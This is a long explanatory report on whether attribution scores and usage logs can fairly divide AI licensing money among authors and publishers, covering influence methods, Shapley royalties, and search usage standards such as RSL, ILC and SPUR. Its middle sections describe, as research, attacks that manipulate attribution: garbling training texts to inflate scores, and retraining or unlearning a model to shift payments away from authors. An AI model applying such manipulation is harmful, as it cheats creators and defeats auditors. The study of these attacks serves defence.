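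TRAK found about 90% of the right texts when one text stated each fact, but fewer than 10% when 50 texts did. EK-FAC fell from 70% to 45%. Guessing would find 2%, since there were 50 facts. TRAK found almost none of the right texts when irrelevant texts worded like the question were added. On a harder task, with invented rules for sorting objects, no gradient method found more than 32%. BM25 did well throughout because the right texts contained invented names and unusual words that made them easy to identify.

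Part of this decline may not be an error. If 50 texts teach the same fact, the true leave-one-out influence of each can be close to zero, because the other 49 still teach it when one is removed. A method could predict that effect correctly and still fail to find the texts from which the model learned the fact.

Yu and colleagues did find two faults they could fix. The usual loss gives little weight to a word that the model already predicts with confidence. If the probability is 99%, the word's gradient is a hundredth of what it would be under an alternative called the log-odds loss. The word that states a fact therefore barely counts once the model has learned that fact. Standard methods also average over the whole text, so a few important words have little effect on the result when there are hundreds of unimportant ones.

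After the researchers switched to log-odds and counted only each text's ten highest-scoring tokens, the share of correct texts rose by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method. In one case with 50 texts per fact and misleading look-alikes, the share rose from 1% to 100%. Switching to log-odds also helped on an existing benchmark of real facts. Retraining without the texts that TRAK ranked highest reduced accuracy by 8% with the original loss and by 40% with log-odds.

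These simple changes produced large gains, so the poor results of older methods should not be treated as a permanent limit. But the new results come from answers one token long, and the best number of tokens to count varied between tasks. Nobody can tune that number for real answers, because the right texts aren't known in advance. Better scoring of single texts also doesn't settle how to treat overlap between texts. *GRASP* (2026) proposes predicting the effect of removing whole groups of texts and correcting for redundancy, which adding up separate scores misses.

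### How far this is from a commercial chatbot

Dagli and colleagues ran the largest of these retraining tests on a general training corpus. They trained models of four sizes, from 286 million to 1.38 billion parameters, on 2.7 to 18.2 billion tokens, and used 256 subsets at each size to calculate the LDS. Their own method, STRIDE, learns small adjustments to the model's internal signals that imitate training on a subset, then identifies the few texts that best explain the pattern. STRIDE scored between 0.16 and 0.18 across all four models, while LoGra scored between 0.11 and 0.13 on the three smaller ones. TF-IDF, a simple comparison of words that doesn't use the model, scored between 0.08 and 0.10.

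All of these scores are far below the 0.31 that LoGra achieved on GPT-2 small. Scale may be one reason, but the two studies also used different texts and different amounts of compression. In the study by Dagli and colleagues, scores did not fall as the models grew almost fivefold, which is mildly encouraging. Still, a corpus of 15 trillion tokens is about 800 times as large as the largest one in that study.

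Tests on bigger models are less direct. Li and colleagues applied LoRIF to the 70-billion-parameter model Apertus, but they covered only 3.8 million fine-tuning texts and checked the results only with the tail-patch test. Sindlinger and colleagues cite an earlier study of models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, in which texts supporting a fact appeared among the 500 highest-scoring texts in only 30% to 55% of cases.

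Computing power is becoming less of an obstacle than accuracy. Preparing the Apertus texts took 200 hours on two graphics processors, with each text cut to 512 tokens. At that rate, preparing 10 billion documents would take about a million processor-hours, which a large AI company could afford. Scoring each answer would then take around 37 minutes of machine time, so the company could score only a sample of answers.

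Collecting societies could not run this calculation themselves, because it requires both the model's parameters and its training texts. Researchers work with models such as OLMo and Apertus because their developers publish both. For a closed commercial model, a society would have to accept the developer's own scores or persuade the developer to give an auditor access.

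## Would influence scores be a fair basis for payment?

Even if an AI company gave an auditor full access, and the auditor could measure exactly how useful any set of texts was to the model, the society would still need a rule for turning those measurements into money. The obvious rule fails when texts overlap.

Suppose a model trained on either of two beekeeping books alone gives answers worth 60, in whatever unit the auditor uses, and a model trained on both gives answers worth 80. Removing one book lowers the value by 20, so each book's score in a removal test is 20. Together, the scores account for only 40 of the 80. Paying for each book at the value it has alone would cost 120, which is more than the two are worth together.

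### The Shapley value

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a solution in 1953. A contributor's Shapley value is the average value it adds over all the orders in which the contributors could join. Each of the two beekeeping books adds 60 if it joins first and 20 if it joins second, so each has a Shapley value of 40. Together, these values equal the 80 that the two books add in total.

For any number of contributors, the Shapley value of contributor *i* is the average, over all orders, of

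*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)

where *S* is the group that joined before *i*, and *v* is the value of a model trained on that group's texts. It is the only rule with four properties that many people consider fair. It hands out the whole value, pays equal contributors equally, and pays nothing to those who add nothing. A contributor's values for two separate answers also add up to its value for both.

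Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI*, turn this into a royalty. For each combination of copyright owners, they train a model on those owners' texts and calculate the probability that it would give the same answer as the finished model gave. They divide this by the probability under a model trained only on public-domain texts, and take the logarithm of the result as the combination's value. They then calculate each owner's Shapley value from these values, replace negative Shapley values with zero and convert the results into percentages of the royalty.

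They tested the idea on text with a 410-million-parameter model and five imaginary owners, each holding one collection. For a medical abstract, the collection of medical abstracts had the highest Shapley value, followed by full medical papers. Wikipedia had a small positive value, and the proceedings of the European Parliament had a negative one. These results are sensible, but the collections were large and very different.

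Converting the values into percentages can hide how little the owners contributed, because percentages always add up to 100. In an image experiment, the four owners were Sprite, Starbucks, Vodafone and Google, and the prompt asked for a logo for Coca-Cola or the courier DHL. The four shares were nearly equal. Wang and colleagues regard this as the right result, since no owner gained an undue advantage. But if a user paid a dollar for the DHL logo, four brands with no particular connection to DHL would still share the royalty.

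The Shapley value can also help determine how large the royalty should be. Wang and colleagues mostly leave that decision to the AI company, but they sketch a version that counts the company as a contributor and assumes nothing can be produced without it. In the beekeeping example, the company would get about 47 of the 80 and each book about 17. The more the books overlap, the larger the company's share, because it can do without any one of them more easily.

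As with categories of text, each added owner doubles the number of models to train, so 20 owners would require training more than a million. At $10 million per training run, that would cost over $10 trillion. Researchers can instead try a random sample of the orders in which owners are added, or estimate the values during a single training run. Wang and colleagues still expect their scheme to work best with "a handful of owners", and they warn that royalties for very small sources may be mostly noise. A collecting society with 100,000 members could therefore use the scheme to divide money between a few large groups, but not between individual members.

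They would also score only a sample of answers and apply the average shares to the company's whole income. This is another survey, and it is accurate only if the price of an answer is unrelated to whose texts influenced it. If lawyers paid $5 for an answer and everyone else paid 5 cents, using an unweighted average would underpay legal publishers.

Texts that a chatbot retrieves are much easier to test, because a company can remove a document from the model's input and generate the answer again without retraining. *Compensation Design* (2026) reports that the search company Parallel already estimates Shapley values for this purpose. *In-Context Credit Assignment via the Core* (2026) proposes a different rule for works in a model's input, which minimizes the largest underpayment of any group of creators. This rule would also give the beekeeping books 40 each.

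### Copies earn money too

The Shapley value assigns a text and its copy equal value. *A Marketplace for Data* (2018) gives the example of two sellers with identical data, who each receive half the money. If one of them submits the data a second time, that seller's share rises to two-thirds. If that seller submitted it 99 times, the share would be 99%.

The effect is weaker when the texts only partly overlap. If the owner of one beekeeping book submitted it twice, that book's payment would rise from 40 to about 47, and the other book's would fall to about 33.

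The Shapley value measures how useful a text was for training, regardless of who did the reporting. If a newspaper breaks a story and nine websites rewrite it without adding anything, all ten versions may be equally useful to the model, and the newspaper would then get a tenth of the money. Developers remove many exact duplicates, but rewritten articles are harder to detect.

*Replication-Robust Payoff-Allocation for Machine Learning Data Markets* (2020) offers a "Robust Shapley value" that removes the gain from copying by giving less weight to some of the added values. The payments may then add up to less than the whole, as they do in a removal test. Wang and colleagues point out that the paper did not examine what happens when a scheme turns the values into percentages, as their own royalty does.

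### Three ways to pay by score

Since nobody can retrain a model for every combination of authors, most practical proposals use attribution scores. *Computational Copyright* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) studied this approach for music generators. The royalty for each generated piece is split among the *K* training pieces with the highest scores, which can be done equally, in proportion to their scores, or by rank. Splitting by rank gives the second piece half as much as the first, and the third piece a third as much as the first.

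They simulated all three rules with 500 generated pieces and 28,000 training pieces. The table gives the percentage of royalties that went to the best-paid 1% of training pieces. An equal division would give them 1%.

| Rule | *K* = 1 | *K* = 10 | *K* = 100 | *K* = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 59.6% | 13.0% | 4.3% | 2.6% |
| In proportion to score | 59.6% | 14.7% | 5.1% | 3.2% |
| By rank | 59.6% | 22.7% | 13.7% | 10.8% |

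The scores were the same in every case, so the differences come entirely from the payment rule. Deng and colleagues call the choice of rule a "tunable knob" for the platform. In a collecting society, the members would have to agree on *K*, and authors with a few very influential works would want a smaller *K* than authors with many minor ones. The members couldn't use the scores to settle that disagreement. The scores' correlation with the results of retraining was also only between 0.30 and 0.41.

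If payment followed influence scores, the owners of a few texts may be paid for almost every answer. *Functional Dependency beyond Similarity* (Han, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which the same few training items had high influence scores whatever the model produced. Earlier researchers traced this to items with very large gradients, such as unusual items and items that the model predicts badly. Han and colleagues split each score into a part common to all outputs, a part shared by a group of similar outputs and a part specific to one output. They tested four music models with six attribution methods, and the common and group parts were substantial every time.

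A society could pay for the common part of a score from a general fund and for the specific part answer by answer. But it would first have to decide whether a high common score means the text helped the model or only that the text is odd and has a large gradient.

### Texts written to score highly

Contributors can alter their texts to raise their influence scores. *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2024) tested this with a small language model trained on Shakespeare. Payment went to the 100 training passages that scored highest for each test passage. The researchers played a cheat who controlled 20 of the 6,274 training passages, and made small changes to the wording of those 20 until an earlier version of the model predicted them badly. This raised the cheat's share of the money from 0.35% to 0.92%, which would be a rise from $3,500 to $9,200 if the pool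 were $1 million.

The cheat needed no access to the scores, the other training texts or the model's parameters, only the ability to query the earlier model. In tests with images, similar attacks multiplied the payment by 1.9 to 6.4, while random changes of the same size made little difference.

A poet with an unusual style might benefit from the same bias. But authors would also have a reason to publish slightly garbled versions of their work for crawlers to collect, and developers would then train on worse text.

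Checking that the model still works well would not necessarily expose a cheat. In *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed*, Gao, Hui and colleagues (2026) studied an arrangement in which organisations train a shared model without handing over their data. One participant added a few artificial examples, chosen to fill gaps in its own data and to resemble useful training. Its measured contribution rose substantially, most honest participants' shares fell, and the model stayed as accurate as before. A large publisher might join such an arrangement, but an individual novelist is very unlikely to.

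### Training a model to owe less

The AI company can also change the scores, because it controls the model. *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated* (2024) demonstrated attacks on influence functions, but only for a simple kind of statistical model. Keating, Torp and colleagues (2026), in *FU-AUTHOR*, have now demonstrated such an attack with a language model. They argue that paying authors by attribution is "incentive-incompatible", meaning that a company can follow the rules, pursue its ordinary interests and end up underpaying authors.

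Researchers trained a very small model, with about 11 million parameters, on 20 popular public-domain books, including *Moby-Dick* and *Jane Eyre*. They treated 15 of the books as if an AI company had to pay for them and the other five as free, and repeated the experiment with five different divisions. The model continued 200 excerpts, ten from each book. At each of 1,000 points in these continuations, the researchers split the money equally among the 1,000 training examples with the highest influence scores. Before any manipulation, 72 cents of every dollar went to the payable books' authors, and the rest was assigned to the free books.

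The researchers then trained the model further on the payable books. In stronger versions of the attack, they also made it "unlearn" the free books by adjusting its parameters so that it predicted their text less accurately.

| Further training | Authors' share, TRAK | Authors' share, LoGra | Accuracy on payable books | Output matched to the right book |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72 cents | 72 cents | 68.1% | 67.4% |
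| On payable books | 65 cents (−9.1%) | 67 cents (−6.9%) | 60.5% | 82.4% |
| The same, with mild unlearning of free books | 47 cents (−35.8%) | 61 cents (−15.3%) | 58.0% | 79.2% |
| The same, with strong unlearning of free books | 26 cents (−62.5%) | 60 cents (−16.7%) | 48.4% | 82.1% |

The accuracy column shows how often the model correctly predicted the next token (a single character in this model) in passages it had not seen from the payable books. For the last column, an AI judge read each continuation and chose which of the 20 books it most resembled.

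The authors' share falls because a well-learned text has smaller gradients, roughly proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model assigns to the correct next token. Suppose *p* starts at 0.5 for both a payable passage and a free one. Further training on the payable passage raises its *p* to 0.9, and unlearning the free passage lowers its *p* to 0.2. The payable passage's gradient shrinks to a fifth, and the free passage's grows by 60%. The free passage's gradient is now eight times as large as the payable one's, although the company has just used the payable passage more.

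Some authors lost much more than the average. The worst-hit author's payment fell by 88.6% under TRAK and 43.4% under LoGra. In a separate demonstration, the researchers used a model trained only on the first *Star Wars* script and *Romeo and Juliet*, and targeted one writer. George Lucas's share for a passage about Luke and the Death Star dropped from 45 cents to 10 cents.

It is less clear whether the company kept the benefit of the books. The AI judge recognised the books more often after the attacks, but the model's accuracy on new passages from them fell from 68.1% to 48.4% in the strongest version of the attack. Accuracy fell even when the researchers only trained the model further on the payable books, probably because it memorised them too closely. A company that damaged a commercial model this badly could easily lose more in sales than it saved in royalties.

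The large cuts also required unlearning. Some developers use unlearning to remove private or dangerous material, but a company would find it harder to explain why it had made its model worse at predicting *Moby-Dick*. Further training alone, which is routine and would not arouse suspicion, saved 7% to 9%.

Keating and colleagues tested only two attribution methods and only English books, plays and scripts, and their model is tiny by commercial standards. They plan tests on models with 8 to 30 billion parameters. Until those results are available, the experiment is good evidence that scores can move in the wrong direction, but it does not reliably show how much money a real company could save.

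The company's incentive to carry out the attack also depends on how the fee is set. In the experiment, the company saves money whenever a free text takes the place of a paid one. If the company owed a fixed fee and the society divided all of it among the payable authors, moving influence to *Moby-Dick* would save nothing. The attack could still distort the authors' shares, but the company would have much less reason to attempt it.

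### Royalty or fixed fee?

Even with honest companies and authors, paying by a noisy score makes an author's income partly random. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *What's a Credit Worth?*, work out when this is worth the trouble. In their model of a music market, a platform pays each creator

fixed fee + *r* × score × revenue

where *r* is the royalty rate. Creators like a higher average income but dislike fluctuations, and a number α measures how strongly they dislike them.

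The quality of the scores also matters. Zhang and colleagues define their informativeness, *I*, as the average change in a creator's true contribution when the measured score changes by one unit. With purely random errors, *I* is 1 for a perfect score and 0 for a useless one. Their recommended royalty rate is

*r* = *I* / α

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1. If α is 2, perfect scores justify a rate of 0.5. If the errors vary as much as the true contributions do, *I* is 0.5 and the rate falls to 0.25. As the scores get worse, the fixed fee makes up more of the payment.

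This formula assumes that somebody wants payments to reflect contributions. A platform that cares only about profit would choose a fixed fee even if the scores were perfect, because it would have to pay creators extra to accept an uncertain income. The case for royalties is stronger if they encourage creators to make better work, and the best royalty rate is much higher in an extension of the model that includes this effect. The effect is probably small for most writers, since few would write a better novel for an AI royalty of a few dollars.

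Zhang and colleagues then measured how informative real scores are. They trained an audio generator further on the catalogues of 22 artists, then trained 22 more versions, each without one artist. They also tested a model that composes melodies and harmonies, using 100 artists. In the audio test, at most one artist had scores precise enough for a royalty to be better than a fixed fee, and with α at 2, none did. In the melody and harmony test, none of the 100 artists had scores that precise.

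For 6 of the 22 audio artists, one method's scores tended to fall when the artist's true contribution rose. Two methods that ranked the artists about equally well produced scores that differed in scale by a factor of about 1,000, so a contract that multiplies a score by revenue would have to specify the scale as well as the method. The signal-to-noise ratio would have to improve by a factor of 25 to 40 for the scores to bring half the benefit that perfect scores would.

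In Zhang and colleagues' model, however, offering everyone the same terms first drives away the creators with the best alternatives, who tend to be distinctive and the hardest for the platform to replace. A blanket licence with equal payments could similarly lose well-known novelists if they could get more by negotiating on their own.

A collecting society can also charge the AI company a fixed fee and use influence scores only to divide the money. The company's bill would then be predictable, but noise in the scores would still affect what each author receives, as noise in photocopying surveys already does.

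### Would scoring whole catalogues help writers?

Zhang and colleagues score each artist's whole catalogue instead of single songs. Scoring writers the same way is attractive because a collecting society has to decide how much to pay each writer.

Adding scores together can cancel out some of the noise. Suppose each of a columnist's articles has a true influence of 1, and the typical error in its score is 10. A single score is then practically useless. For 100 articles, the total influence is 100, and if the errors are independent, the typical error in the total is also about 100 (10 × √100). For 10,000 articles, the total influence would be about ten times the typical error.

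Averaging out scoring errors across a catalogue works well for a newspaper, less well for a columnist and not at all for someone who has written one book. The errors in one writer's scores may also be related. If a method overrates unusual prose, it will overrate everything an eccentric stylist has written, and a bigger catalogue won't correct that.

Each writer's work would also be a far smaller share of the corpus than each artist's was in these experiments. There were only 22 musicians, whereas a novelist with 20 books of 130,000 tokens each would account for about one part in 5.8 million of a 15-trillion-token corpus. The musicians' scores were too noisy even though the researchers scored whole catalogues, so a typical writer's would presumably be noisier.

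Some evidence suggests that attribution methods can pick up an author's style. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, researchers had a model continue a sentence from a book and looked for the training texts that influenced the result. Their method did better than a word search and an earlier attribution method. But they had no independent record of the true influences, so they assumed that the influential texts would resemble the book's style. A payment system would need to check that assumption by retraining.

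### Possible safeguards

An independent auditor is the usual answer to worries about manipulation. It would prevent crude fraud, such as submitting a different model for inspection, and stop contributors from tampering with scores they report themselves. Zhang and colleagues show that creators could gain by making their reported scores look steadier than they are, and that no contract of the simple kind they study can remove this incentive. They suggest collecting societies as one possible auditor.

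But Keating and colleagues already assume an honest auditor who has authentic copies of the books and the same model that produced the answers. The company in their experiment doesn't know which attribution method the auditor uses and never sees a score. The attack still works because it changes the model itself.

Fixing the attribution method in advance would prevent either side from choosing the one that suits it after seeing the results, but it would also give cheats a stable target. The method could at least correct for the size of gradients, which both kinds of attack exploit. *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (Liu, Serrà and colleagues, 2026) does this for image generators by scaling gradients to a standard length, so that large ones cannot dominate. Han and colleagues describe such scaling as a way to reduce the problem of items that score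 highly for everything. It should make manipulation harder, but researchers would have to repeat the attacks on text models to find out how much.

Another option is to penalise cheating financially. *AME* (2026) proposes a system in which participants pay a deposit, auditors check some of the results, and each participant builds a reputation. The system has been tested mainly on image generation, and its penalties only in simulations. Auditors must also be able to recognise cheating, which is difficult when the suspicious act is ordinary further training.

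A contract could restrict that training, but a complete ban would be unrealistic because developers need to correct faults and add new knowledge. They could instead log all further training and explain any unlearning of texts for which they owe nothing. The auditor could also calculate the scores on a copy of the model saved before further training began. That would defeat the attack in the experiment, but it would ignore anything the model learned later, and a company could still adjust the main training run by repeating some texts more than others.

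Scoring large groups of texts would avoid much of the noise. An auditor could train small models on every combination of a few broad categories and calculate Shapley values directly, without gradients that someone could manipulate. If the company paid a fixed fee and each author's payment were capped, neither side would gain much by manipulating the result. But the society would need another rule to divide each category's money among its authors.

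## Can the use of texts in AI search be counted?

A chatbot that searches before it answers works with a few dozen texts at a time, not billions, and each text has a web address. The software selects these texts for each answer and can easily record which ones it selected. A complete record of use is therefore technically possible, but the AI company would hold nearly all of it.

### One question, thirty pages

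Suppose someone asks a chatbot which headphones are best for a long flight. A crawler has probably already downloaded pages from the review sites. Other software has sorted the copies into an index, which lets a computer find pages by word or by meaning. The system searches the index for the question and finds, say, 30 pages that might help. It may fetch fresh copies of some of them. It then ranks the pages and copies text from the best few into the prompt, which is all the text the model receives before it writes. The model writes an answer, and the system attaches links to some of the pages.

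OpenAttribution, a nonprofit that develops a standard for recording these steps, gives a similar example in *Know when AI uses your content*. An imaginary AI agent fetches 30 articles but loads only three into the prompt. In the sample records, a headphone review takes up 4,200 tokens of the prompt, and the answer paraphrases it in 85 tokens.

| Step | What the AI company can log | What the publisher can see |
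|---|---|---|
| Crawl | The page's address and the time | The request, in its server log |
| Index | The stored copy and its age | Nothing |
| Retrieve | All 30 candidates | A request, but only for a fresh copy |
| Rank | The order of the pages | Nothing |
| Place in the prompt | Which texts went in, and how many tokens | Nothing |
| Answer | The full wording | Only answers to questions it asks itself |
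| Cite | The links shown and clicked | The same, plus readers who click through to its site |

The media journalist Langer says that even at the retrieval step, a single request in the publisher's log may represent a thousand uses of a stored copy.

Sometimes the chatbot's operator never visits the site. The News Media Alliance (2025), which lobbies for American publishers, complains that search engines copy websites for their indexes and then resell the content for other uses. The publisher sees only the search engine's crawler. Other firms sell scraped pages and search results directly to AI developers. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *SPUR releases AI content tracking standard, invites tech firms to advisory board*, reports that companies can use free credits from such services to get articles much faster than they can negotiate a licence.

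### Fetched, used and cited

Testing a retrieved page requires no retraining, so the company could calculate Shapley values for the three pages in the prompt from eight answers, one for each combination of pages, including none. It would need to generate each answer several times, because chatbots vary their wording, and someone would have to decide how to score the answers. The company could still do this for a sample of questions.

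Counting every use requires a simpler measure, such as the events in the company's log. Which event to count depends on what the payment is for. If the company pays for copying, it may owe something for all 30 headphone pages, because the system copied them all. If it pays for help with the answer, 27 of the pages contributed nothing, except perhaps as comparisons for the ranking software.

OpenAttribution favours counting grounding, which it records when a text enters the prompt. A text in the prompt doesn't always influence the answer. Given three reviews, the model may rely on one and ignore the other two. OpenAttribution therefore goes too far when it describes grounded texts as the ones that actually influenced the response. Counting citations would miss some influential texts, because a review can supply a fact or prevent a mistake without being linked.

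A cited page may also have had no influence on the answer. The model might have learned in training that certain headphones fold flat, then linked to a retrieved review that mentions it. A reader who follows the link will find that the review supports the claim, even though the claim didn't come from it. Removing the review from the prompt would reveal this, because the model would still make the claim. But the test fails if two reviews state the same battery life. As with the two beekeeping books, removing either one may change nothing because the other contains the same information.

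If the user asks nine follow-up questions while the review stays in the prompt, the system has used it once if the unit is a conversation, or ten times if the unit is an answer. OpenAttribution's sample record covers a whole session, so it would show one use. If two companies used different units, a collecting society couldn't add their figures together.

### From RSL to the Internet Licensing Collective

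The Internet Licensing Collective (ILC), a nonprofit that licenses web content to AI companies, has begun to base payments on such counts. It started as the RSL Collective, named after Really Simple Licensing, a format websites use to state their terms for AI companies.

A website's robots.txt file can only admit or refuse a crawler. With RSL, according to Digiday, a publisher can add terms such as a fee for each crawl or for each answer. Creative Commons' *Integrating choices in open standards* (2025) describes an early draft of RSL that also let publishers permit free use in return for visible credit and a working link. The RSL Collective told a House of Lords committee in January 2026 that a website could use RSL to refuse AI training or AI summaries and still appear in ordinary search results. According to its evidence, *The RSL 1.0 Standard*, more than 1,500 publishers, technology companies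 and other organisations had announced their support.

Supporting a format costs a publisher little, but it doesn't oblige any AI company to pay, so the Collective also offered to negotiate on publishers' behalf. Its head of partnerships, John Boyden, explained the terms in a webinar, which Veseling (2026) reported in *RSL's AI-use compensation plan for news*. Publishers pay no membership fee, and the Collective covers its costs by keeping a percentage of what it collects, as the American music society ASCAP does. Publishers may join one month and leave the next, and may make their own deals with AI companies.

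These terms make it easy to recruit members. They also mean that an AI company could pay for a repertoire and then lose the best parts of it, as Zhang and colleagues' model of the music market would predict.

On 12 November 2026 the Collective took its new name and announced its first commercial licensee, the AI search engine Yahoo Scout. According to the press release quoted in *The Internet Licensing Collective Pays Publisher For AI Usage* (Schwartz, 2026), its members are more than 3,000 media brands, content owners and publishing platforms.

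The RSL Collective's launch announcement had already named Yahoo as a supporter, and Boyden listed it among the publishers that the Collective represented. Yahoo may therefore get some of its money back if Scout uses Yahoo's articles. A contract with OpenAI or Google would be much stronger evidence that AI companies are willing to pay.

The payment model has changed. In *The Collective Rights Platform for the AI-first Internet*, the RSL Collective promised publishers a royalty every time an AI system used their content to generate an output, so the AI company's bill would grow with use. *Yahoo becomes first licensee of 'Spotify-like' collective AI content licensing model* (Guaglione, 2026) reports that Yahoo instead pays a blanket fee that depends on revenue. ILC's co-founder Doug Leeds promises publishers a transparent system but declined to tell Guaglione how much Yahoo pays.

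Leeds said that the percentage rises as the licensee's revenue grows. If a licence charged 5% on revenue of $10 million and 10% on revenue of $100 million (invented figures), the fee would rise from $500,000 to $10 million. This suits new companies, which pay little until their revenue grows. But publishers share the risk, because a company with a popular chatbot and almost no income could use their articles constantly and owe very little.

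On launch day, Mather Economics, an analytics firm for publishers, estimated that collective licences could bring publishers 15% to 35% of AI companies' revenue. Guaglione reports that this could exceed the US market for display advertising within three years. Mather works in the publishing industry, which would benefit if AI companies believed the figure. The estimate relies on the revenues of OpenAI and Anthropic and on scaling laws, which describe how models improve with more training data, so it is weak evidence of what Yahoo or any other company will agree to pay for texts in AI search.

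### How much should a display count?

ILC divides the fee using records of how texts were used. It considers whether the system retrieved a text, used it for grounding or displayed it, and whether the answer credited the publisher. *Yahoo becomes first licensee of "Spotify-like" collective AI content licensing model* (Deck, 2026) quotes an example in which a publisher whose text Scout uses to check a fact may get less than the Associated Press would get for detailed election results displayed under its name.

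The weights given to these uses can matter as much as the counts. Suppose that in one month Scout uses publisher A's articles for 6,000 groundings that readers never see, and displays 2,000 citations of publisher B's articles. The table shows how invented weights would divide the money if these were the only two publishers.

| Rule | A's points | B's points | A's share | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
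| Every use counts once | 6,000 | 2,000 | 75% | 25% |
| A display counts three times | 6,000 | 6,000 | 50% | 50% |
| The same, plus one point for the grounding behind each display | 6,000 | 8,000 | 43% | 57% |
| A display counts ten times | 6,000 | 20,000 | 23% | 77% |

Yahoo owes the same amount in every row. The third row shows that even a small ambiguity matters. A text has to enter the prompt before the model can quote it, so B could reasonably claim credit for both the grounding and the display.

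There is a good case for giving more weight to displays. A displayed passage is more likely to save the reader a visit to the original article. It is also more likely to infringe copyright under Advocate General Szpunar's test, which is whether the answer recognisably reuses the article's expression. Anyone who sees the answer can also check that the passage was displayed.

The case for paying more when the publisher gets credit is weaker. A credited publisher may gain readers and a better reputation from the answer, while an uncredited one gets only the money. If the purpose is to compensate publishers for lost visits, a link might justify a smaller payment. ILC's approach makes more sense if the money is meant to reward content good enough to name.

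Weights also make publishers' shares depend on how the product is designed. If Yahoo redesigned Scout to show half as many sources, 1,000 of B's displays would become ordinary groundings. With displays counting three times, B would have 4,000 points and its share would fall from 50% to 40%, although Scout still used its articles just as often. Yahoo would save nothing from this redesign, but if its bill depended on the weighted count, it could cut the bill by crediting fewer publishers.

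### Charging at the gate

Pay-per-crawl, which Cloudflare and TollBit offer, avoids most of these arguments. Software in front of the website detects AI crawlers and requires payment before sending the page. The publisher can count the requests itself, so it needs no report from the AI company. The same count determines how much is owed and to whom, so there is no shared fund to divide.

Prices start at a tenth of a cent per page, according to *Prebid maps 4 AI payment models for publishers, from $0.001 a page* (Rijo, 2026). At that price, the AI company would pay 3 cents to fetch all 30 headphone pages, 2.7 cents of it for pages it didn't use. If it stored one of the reviews and used it for 1,000 answers, the publisher would still get only a tenth of a cent. So pay-per-crawl gives AI companies a reason to keep copies longer, unless the contract sets a time limit or charges for each use.

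It also works only on crawlers that identify themselves or that the software can detect, and a company can avoid it by buying the text from a scraping service. Creative Commons, which has long campaigned for an open web, cautiously supports such systems. It thinks they could restrain powerful companies, but worries that they could make knowledge on the web harder to reach.

Large publishers often prefer to negotiate directly. Rijo's article on Prebid puts the biggest deals at up to $50 million a year. The publisher keeps the whole fee, but most of these deals go to the largest groups. Some do not depend on use. Langer reports that *Le Monde* has guaranteed minimum payments from OpenAI, Perplexity and Meta. The newspaper's chief executive, Louis Dreyfus, sees little reason to join a coalition and pay fees to let others lead.

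Digiday reports that Factiva, which sells licensed news to businesses, is pursuing royalties for publishers based on how its clients' private AI systems use the publishers' articles. Counting uses should be easier there than on the open web, because the articles stay inside a closed system and the client has signed a contract.

Google's pilot programme pays about 100 publishers unequal amounts for AI answers. *Google pays about 100 publishers for AI answers, some under $1,000* (Rijo, 2026) reports that one early participant gets more than $1 million a year, while small and midsize sites get less than 0.1% of their advertising revenue. For a site that earns $500,000 from advertising, that is less than $500. The gap may reflect differences in how much Google uses each publisher's texts, but a publisher would need Google's records to check.

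### A common usage report

The SPUR coalition (Standards for Publisher Usage Rights) wants AI companies to send publishers those records in a standard format. *The Guardian*, the *Financial Times*, the BBC, Sky News and *The Telegraph* founded it in early 2026. By October it had more than 80 members in over 20 countries, as Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *NYT, AFP and The Economist join SPUR coalition on AI content use*. SPUR develops standards and a licensing framework, but the Reuters Institute notes that it is not a collective.

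SPUR's format has five events, which Tobitt (2026) explains in *SPUR publishes 'common language' for tracking AI use of publisher content*:

- retrieval, when the system gets the text
- grounding, when the text enters the prompt
- citation, when the answer refers to it
- display, when the user sees the reference or an excerpt
- engagement, when the user clicks, copies or shares something, or tells an AI agent to act

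An AI company would report retrieval even when it took the text from a stored copy, which would fill the largest gap in publishers' logs. Under the draft *SPUR Content Telemetry Profile*, a compliant company reports each event separately, as it happens, to an address the publisher chooses. A licence written in RSL can make these reports a condition of use. It can also limit them to identifying the content the system used, leaving out the user's question.

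The standard cannot require anyone to report. In July 2026, Langer found that licensing firms such as TollBit and Redpine planned to adopt it, but no leading AI developer had committed to it. Rijo (2026) reports in *Judge Mehta dismisses Penske's Google AI Overviews antitrust suit* that SPUR published version 1.0 on 2 October and invited OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft to join an advisory board.

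The court ruling in that article's title shows why contracts matter as much as records. Penske Media, which owns *Rolling Stone* and *Variety*, argued that Google had broken a bargain in which publishers supplied content in return for visitors. Judge Amit Mehta acknowledged the harm to journalists but dismissed the case because Google had never promised any specific amount of traffic. "An expectation is not an agreement," he wrote. Likewise, even with a perfect log of 6,000 groundings, nobody would have to pay for them unless a contract or a law set a price.

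American music services already work under such a law. Since January 2021, they have been able to use songs under a blanket licence run by the Mechanical Licensing Collective (MLC). According to the MLC, services that choose this licence must send it royalty payments and usage reports. The MLC then matches the reports to songs and pays songwriters and music publishers every month.

Services have to report each type of subscription separately. The MLC gives the example of a service with individual, family and student plans and two bundles with other products, which has to report on all five. AI search would need something similar, because one answer may go to a paying subscriber and another to a free user. A licence tied to revenue also has to specify which income counts. If a company sold its chatbot together with email and storage for $20 a month, the parties would have to agree how much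 of the $20 came from the chatbot.

Music has a simpler unit of use, too. Leeds compares ILC with Spotify but adds that "a song is a song is a song", while content on the web varies much more. A play is a reasonably clear event, but an AI search could use one sentence from a 4,200-token review to check a battery's capacity or quote half the review, and those are quite different uses.

Even music services cannot always identify whom to pay. The MLC will eventually divide money for unmatched songs by market share, so publishers of matched songs will receive money that other songs earned. ILC should have fewer unmatched uses because a web address usually identifies the site. But ILC pays publishers and creators who have joined, and a freelance journalist's share will depend on their contract with the newspaper.

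### Fake questions and missing reports

Under a blanket fee, publishers can gain by creating fake uses. Suppose publishers A and B each have 6,000 points, so they split $100,000 equally, and each displayed citation earns three points. B then runs a program that asks Scout 2,000 questions about B's own articles, and each answer displays one citation to them. B's points rise to 12,000 and its share rises to two-thirds, so it gains $16,667, or more than $8 per question.

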